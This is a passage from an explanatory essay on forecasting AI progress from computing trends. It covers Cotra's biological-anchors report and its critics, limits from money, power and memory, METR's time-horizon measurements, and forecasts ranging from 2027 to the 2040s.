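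Cotra based her rate for algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by about 68 per cent a year. She lowered the rate to about 30 per cent because researchers can tune their methods to one well-defined test more easily than to a model that can do everything. The worry was sensible, but the adjustment moved her further from the later estimate of 200 per cent and accounts for nearly a third of the error in this rate. Alexander attributes the rest to her choice of benchmark, because AlexNet's score had become an easy target. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and spent less time on it than on any other part of her model.

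The later estimate is also uncertain. If it mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage at larger sizes, some of the error really came from how fast developers scaled up, and it was a mistake to look for a single yearly rate at which methods improve.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the date moved to about 2030. Alexander concluded that Cotra's approach was sound and that one badly estimated number had ruined the answer. He also wrote that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but he was comparing her forecast with newer forecasts. Nobody has yet trained a transformative model in Cotra's sense, so events have disproved some of her inputs but not her median.

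### The critics of biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method. He didn't believe that the amount of computing done by brains or by evolution could show how much an artificial system would need, because engineers would build it differently. He also expected researchers to discover new approaches, which a forecast that assumed steady algorithmic progress would miss. He argued that if the current approach was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first, so the forecast date should be earlier.

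Alexander credited Yudkowsky with the right conclusion but not the right reason. He saw no change of approach large enough to invalidate the model, since scaling laws had mostly held and progress had been smooth enough to measure. Yudkowsky's argument had allowed for this, because he expected an early date if either the existing approach succeeded quickly or somebody found a new one. His argument is a strong reason to doubt confident forecasts of a late date, but it can't be used to calculate how early the date will be.

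Critics replied to Alexander that such a change had happened. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which uses computing after training. The critics pointed out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used around 100 times more than the last. A forecast that counts only training compute would miss this improvement. Defenders of Cotra answered that long reasoning soon becomes expensive, so it gave a large gain once without changing the long-run trend. Both sides may be right, because an improvement worth a year or two matters a lot to a forecast for 2030 but hardly matters to one for the 2050s.

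The same critics objected to the averaging. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. If five quantities are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. This fails when one of the quantities is wrong by a factor of a million or has nothing to do with the question. The critics thought Cotra should have noticed this problem with the nematodes, since the computing done inside individual worms has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind. Alexander answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain working on tasks of hours to days. Including the worms therefore had little effect on the result, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong.

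The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, that the report's length obscured how much its forecast depended on the assumption that Moore's Law would continue. If computing grows enough, even the highest anchor is eventually reached. He added that the report's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image recognition. Moore's Law turned out to matter less than he thought, because spending grew so fast, but he was right that one or two weakly supported numbers determined the forecast.

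Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the model left so little room for this error because it used single values rather than ranges for the rates of algorithmic progress and falling prices. With ranges, Cotra's median could have stayed in the 2050s while her uncertainty grew. Instead, she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

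### Sceptics who were wrong, and one who won

Some people who doubted hardware-based forecasts made worse predictions than Moravec or Cotra. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned in print that chips were close to their limits. A chip then held about 10,000 components, with details of about three micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. They expected too much heat, too few impurity atoms for transistors to behave consistently, and memory cells that natural radiation could erase. Other engineers solved each problem, often with techniques that had existed in laboratories for years, and progress accelerated.

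In 1996, major newspapers and scientific magazines published a second wave of warnings that progress in electronics might end within a decade. Component counts kept growing, so the warnings were wrong about Moore's Law. But clock speeds stalled around 2003, so anyone who meant the speed of a single processor was nearly right. Moravec was too dismissive of these warnings. He expected components based on quantum interference to begin taking over in the following decade, and they didn't. Designers instead continued the trend in price-performance by arranging ordinary transistors to do many calculations at once.

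AI sceptics' forecasts are harder to score because most gave no dates. Moravec reported that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. That forecast can't be settled yet, but accurate dictation, usable translation and fluent conversation all arrived within about 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with a timescale of centuries. Bar-Hillel's claim that no program could choose correctly between two meanings of "pen" failed more clearly.

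In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times what Moravec considered necessary. About ten RTX 5090 cards now provide that much. McCarthy was probably right, because the systems that now recognise objects and hold conversations depend on methods that didn't exist in 1976. He also maintained that the computers of the time were fast enough, which nobody has come close to showing in the fifty years since.

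In 1968 the chess player David Levy, a sceptic, bet several computer scientists that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in August 1978 by defeating a program from Northwestern University in the deciding match. The program won one game and drew another, a closer result than Levy had expected. It ran on a computer that executed 14 million instructions a second, about ten times as fast as earlier chess machines. In 1989 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat Levy four games to none.

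## What can computing trends tell a forecaster now?

Few forecasters still compare a chip with a brain, but most still reason from computing power. To get from a trend in computing to a date for capable machines, they need four claims to hold:

1. The computing power available for AI will keep growing at a known rate.
2. Forecasters can estimate beforehand how much of it a particular ability needs.
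3. Once that much is affordable, researchers will have methods that put it to use.
4. A system that scores well on tests will also do useful work reliably.

Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance and treats them as independent should give all four together only 41 per cent. The claims aren't really independent, since more computing also makes it easier to find methods. If one of them fails, that usually changes when the machines will come, but doesn't show that they never will. Cotra was nearly right about computing in 2020, but her date was too late because methods improved faster than she assumed.

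### Money, electricity and memory

The clearest limit on training compute is money. The cost of training the largest language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and GPT-4 used up perhaps $30 million worth of chips. At that rate, one training run would use up about $190 billion worth in 2030 and $8 trillion worth in 2033, roughly a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow within several years, even if chips keep improving. If spending stopped growing and a dollar still bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, training compute would rise 29-fold in a decade, compared with almost ten-million-fold at the recent pace.

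In a 2024 study of other limits, Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Electricity was the tightest constraint, because such a run would need around 6 gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. Chip supply was the next tightest, and it depends partly on how fast manufacturers can make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4, developers would reach that size near the end of 2028. Growth would have to slow around then unless developers found more power than Epoch AI expected.

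Slow memory can also hold computing back. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* reported in 2023 that chips' arithmetic had become 90,000 times faster over twenty years, but the main memory that feeds them only 30 times faster. It calculated that if developers kept the time spent waiting for memory from more than doubling, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. xAI passed the 2040 figure within about two years by training Grok 4 with about 24 times as much computing as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The article had mentioned ways around the limit, such as programs that fetch data less often and stacked memory, which then cost about $120 a gigabyte, compared with $3 for ordinary memory.

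It also projected that manufacturers would stop shrinking transistors around 2030. Below a certain size, heat switches transistors on and off at random, and light can't print much finer patterns. Engineers have found ways past most earlier limits, and stacking transistors in layers could still raise their density at least tenfold. For the next few years, raising enough money and building enough power stations look harder than overcoming these physical limits.

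### How much a slowdown would delay

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing would delay AI progress. It measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR, the research nonprofit where Becker works, had found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

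Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve at a pace that depends on how much computing researchers have for experiments. Computing and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, and from this they derived a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computing

If computing grows half as fast, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

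As a check, they compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Methods stay the same within a family, so the rule predicts a straight line between computing and time horizon on a logarithmic scale. One common slope accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within families and tests, though the line flattened a little for the largest models. Much of the flattening disappeared when they adjusted for the bigger Llama models having trained on no more text than the smaller ones. They did not consider the evidence decisive, because it covered only two families and most horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

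They then use OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, a milestone five doublings beyond that point arrives 35 months late, and one ten doublings beyond it arrives 70 months late.

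These dates already look too late, because horizons have grown faster since. At one doubling every four months, a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 would reach one working month, or about 167 hours, by the middle of 2027. A slowdown in 2028 would then come too late to delay that milestone, but it would still delay much harder ones if progress in methods depends on computing as Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

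### Average error and particular skills

A scaling law forecasts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text. Under the law OpenAI published in 2020, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, but Asterisk notes that it is hard to say what that means for a model's abilities. The loss is averaged over every word in a huge collection of text, and hardly any of those words are answers to sums, for example, so a model could learn to add with almost no change in its loss.

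Skills that take many steps can also seem to appear abruptly when only finished tasks are scored, even if accuracy on each step improves smoothly. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake in 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it does so in 82 per cent of attempts.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such jumps. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple sums until training compute passed about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps disappear if the examiner gives partial credit, for instance for each correct digit. They were largely right, but this helps a forecaster only where partial credit is possible and somebody recorded it before the jump.

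OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's loss and its success rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. The trend was misleading on a test of judging a bet by its odds rather than by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Forecasting a skill seems possible when smaller models already show some of it.

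Some forecasters now avoid comparisons with the brain and instead ask what time horizon a dangerous or useful system would need. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI systems would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to seriously speed up their own development. This guess could also be wrong, but an error in it would shift the forecast less than an error in a count of nematodes. If horizons double every four months, a target that is ten times too low makes the date only 13 months too early.

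### Do methods follow the hardware?

Moravec had seen programs improve as soon as researchers got faster machines, and he expected this to continue. The model used by Whitfill and colleagues expresses his view as an equation in which, in the long run, methods improve in proportion to the growth of computing for experiments. The constant of proportionality is larger when extra computing helps research more and smaller when good ideas get harder to find. Cheap computing also attracts people to research, because a student is more likely to try an idea that can be tested overnight.

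Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 digit reader, thinks that human-level intelligence will require new ideas and that making language models larger won't be enough. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company, AMI Labs, that works on a different approach. In his view, a capable system must predict what its actions will do in the physical world and use those predictions to plan, and text is a poor source for learning to do this. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The child's optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, around as much as all the text used to train a large language model. His networks learn from video by predicting a summary of what happens next, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

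Counting bytes exaggerates how much information the child has learned from, since each moment looks almost the same as the one before. LeCun has also been wrong about what text can teach. In a 2022 interview he said that a language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. Bar-Hillel made the same kind of mistake about boxes and pens. But LeCun's main claim is about machines that act in the world, and the evidence supports that claim better. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots cleaning up kitchens in homes that were new to them. Robots still can't do this reliably, although language models have had millions of times more computing than AlexNet.

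The opposite possibility is that AI systems take over the search for methods. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how far this had gone, and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi summarises their main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

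Outsiders can't check this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help competitors, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration.

If more spending explains the progress, that progress will slow when spending does, and forecasts based on computing remain usable. If AI systems are doing the work of researchers, methods could keep improving quickly even after growth in chips slows. Whitfill and colleagues excluded that second case by assuming that computing limits research and labour does not.

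### What a time horizon measures

In the absence of a better yardstick, many of these arguments use the same graph. The AI Futures Project, quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation produces it:

1. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate.
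2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools such as a command line, tries each task six times.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and the shorter length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

An agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of success across tasks that take people two hours, though it usually works several times faster than a person. Its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again does not help a user whose task is one that the agent always fails.

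METR estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added to its results in May 2026, at 16 hours or more. Published estimates of the model's 80 per cent horizon are between three and four hours. If the 50 per cent horizon is exactly 16 hours and the same curve continued to higher success rates, the 99 per cent horizon would be between four and ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent figure because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. But the calculation illustrates why a model that can sometimes complete a two-day task may still need somebody to check its work on a ten-minute one.

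METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its collection contains too few long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recounts predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the measurement was so noisy that the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66. Mythos Preview passed the bottom of her range in May. As in 2020, she had underestimated the pace of progress.

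The trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) reported that the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold gain from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed the easier range mostly in 2023 and 2024, so the graph probably overstates progress in those years. Growth since then has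 been in the harder range.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

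This fits how developers train them. A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, so developers can train a model on millions of such problems and reward each success. More computing allows more of this training, but only on tasks that a computer can score, and nobody can automatically check whether a research question was worth asking.

### The same agents at work

Two AI companies have published figures from their own research, where the tasks are messier than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the company estimated a person would need:

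| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when the task was monitoring a training run, 35 per cent when it was starting one, and 25 per cent when it was writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated from these data that OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he raised the figure to allow for impossible or unclear assignments. The equivalent at Google was about nine minutes. Projections from METR's graph were 33 times greater than the OpenAI figure and 41 times greater than the Google figure.

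Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who have never seen the project, while an insider may do the same job up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies here, the tests overstate performance at work by a factor of three or four, or about two doublings.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than in the projections. OpenAI's table shows faster growth at lower success rates. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the length of task more than doubled in seven months, about the pace that METR measured up to 2025. So agents are quickly becoming able to do longer jobs some of the time, but only slowly becoming dependable on short ones. Occasional success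 is enough when failures are easy to spot, as when a researcher runs ten attempts at a program and keeps the one that passes its tests. A company that lets an agent pay its invoices can't choose among attempts in this way, so it needs the agent to be dependable.

Users notice a similar split. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the reactions he saw were also negative.

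### Forecasts from 2027 to the 2040s

The AI Futures Project now has the earliest dates of the well-known forecasters. Its model starts from growth in computing and adds a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves their successors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wrote in November 2026 that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The group thinks an AI that can fully automate AI research will probably arrive in 2027. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such an AI existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had deliberately slowed development. Mother Jones found that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most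 expect the extreme dangers in a few years, not within months.

Other forecasters name later dates. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, current estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across most intellectual work) run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. People who name still later dates mostly expect today's methods to fail, so they reject the third claim.

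Epoch AI bases its forecast most directly on the computing trend. In a 2025 report, it extrapolated the growth of training compute and benchmark scores to 2030, and expected that AI systems would by then be able to write complex scientific software from a description. It gave no date for general intelligence.

The forecasts range from 2027 to the 2040s, probably in part because they use different definitions. An AI could automate AI research well before it matched lawyers, architects and managers at their jobs. Different expectations about chips explain hardly any of the gap. If the first milestone is only a year away, a power shortage in 2028 would come too late to affect it. Forecasters mostly disagree about the fourth claim, whether success on tests carries over to work that nobody can score automatically, and about how much AI systems then speed up the search for new methods.

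The 33-fold gap in Naam's comparison equals about five doublings. If agents' performance at OpenAI doubles every four months, as on METR's graph, then in about 20 months they will do at work what the tests suggest they can do today. If the length of task they can handle dependably doubles only once a year, that will take five years, and their test results will have improved further by then.
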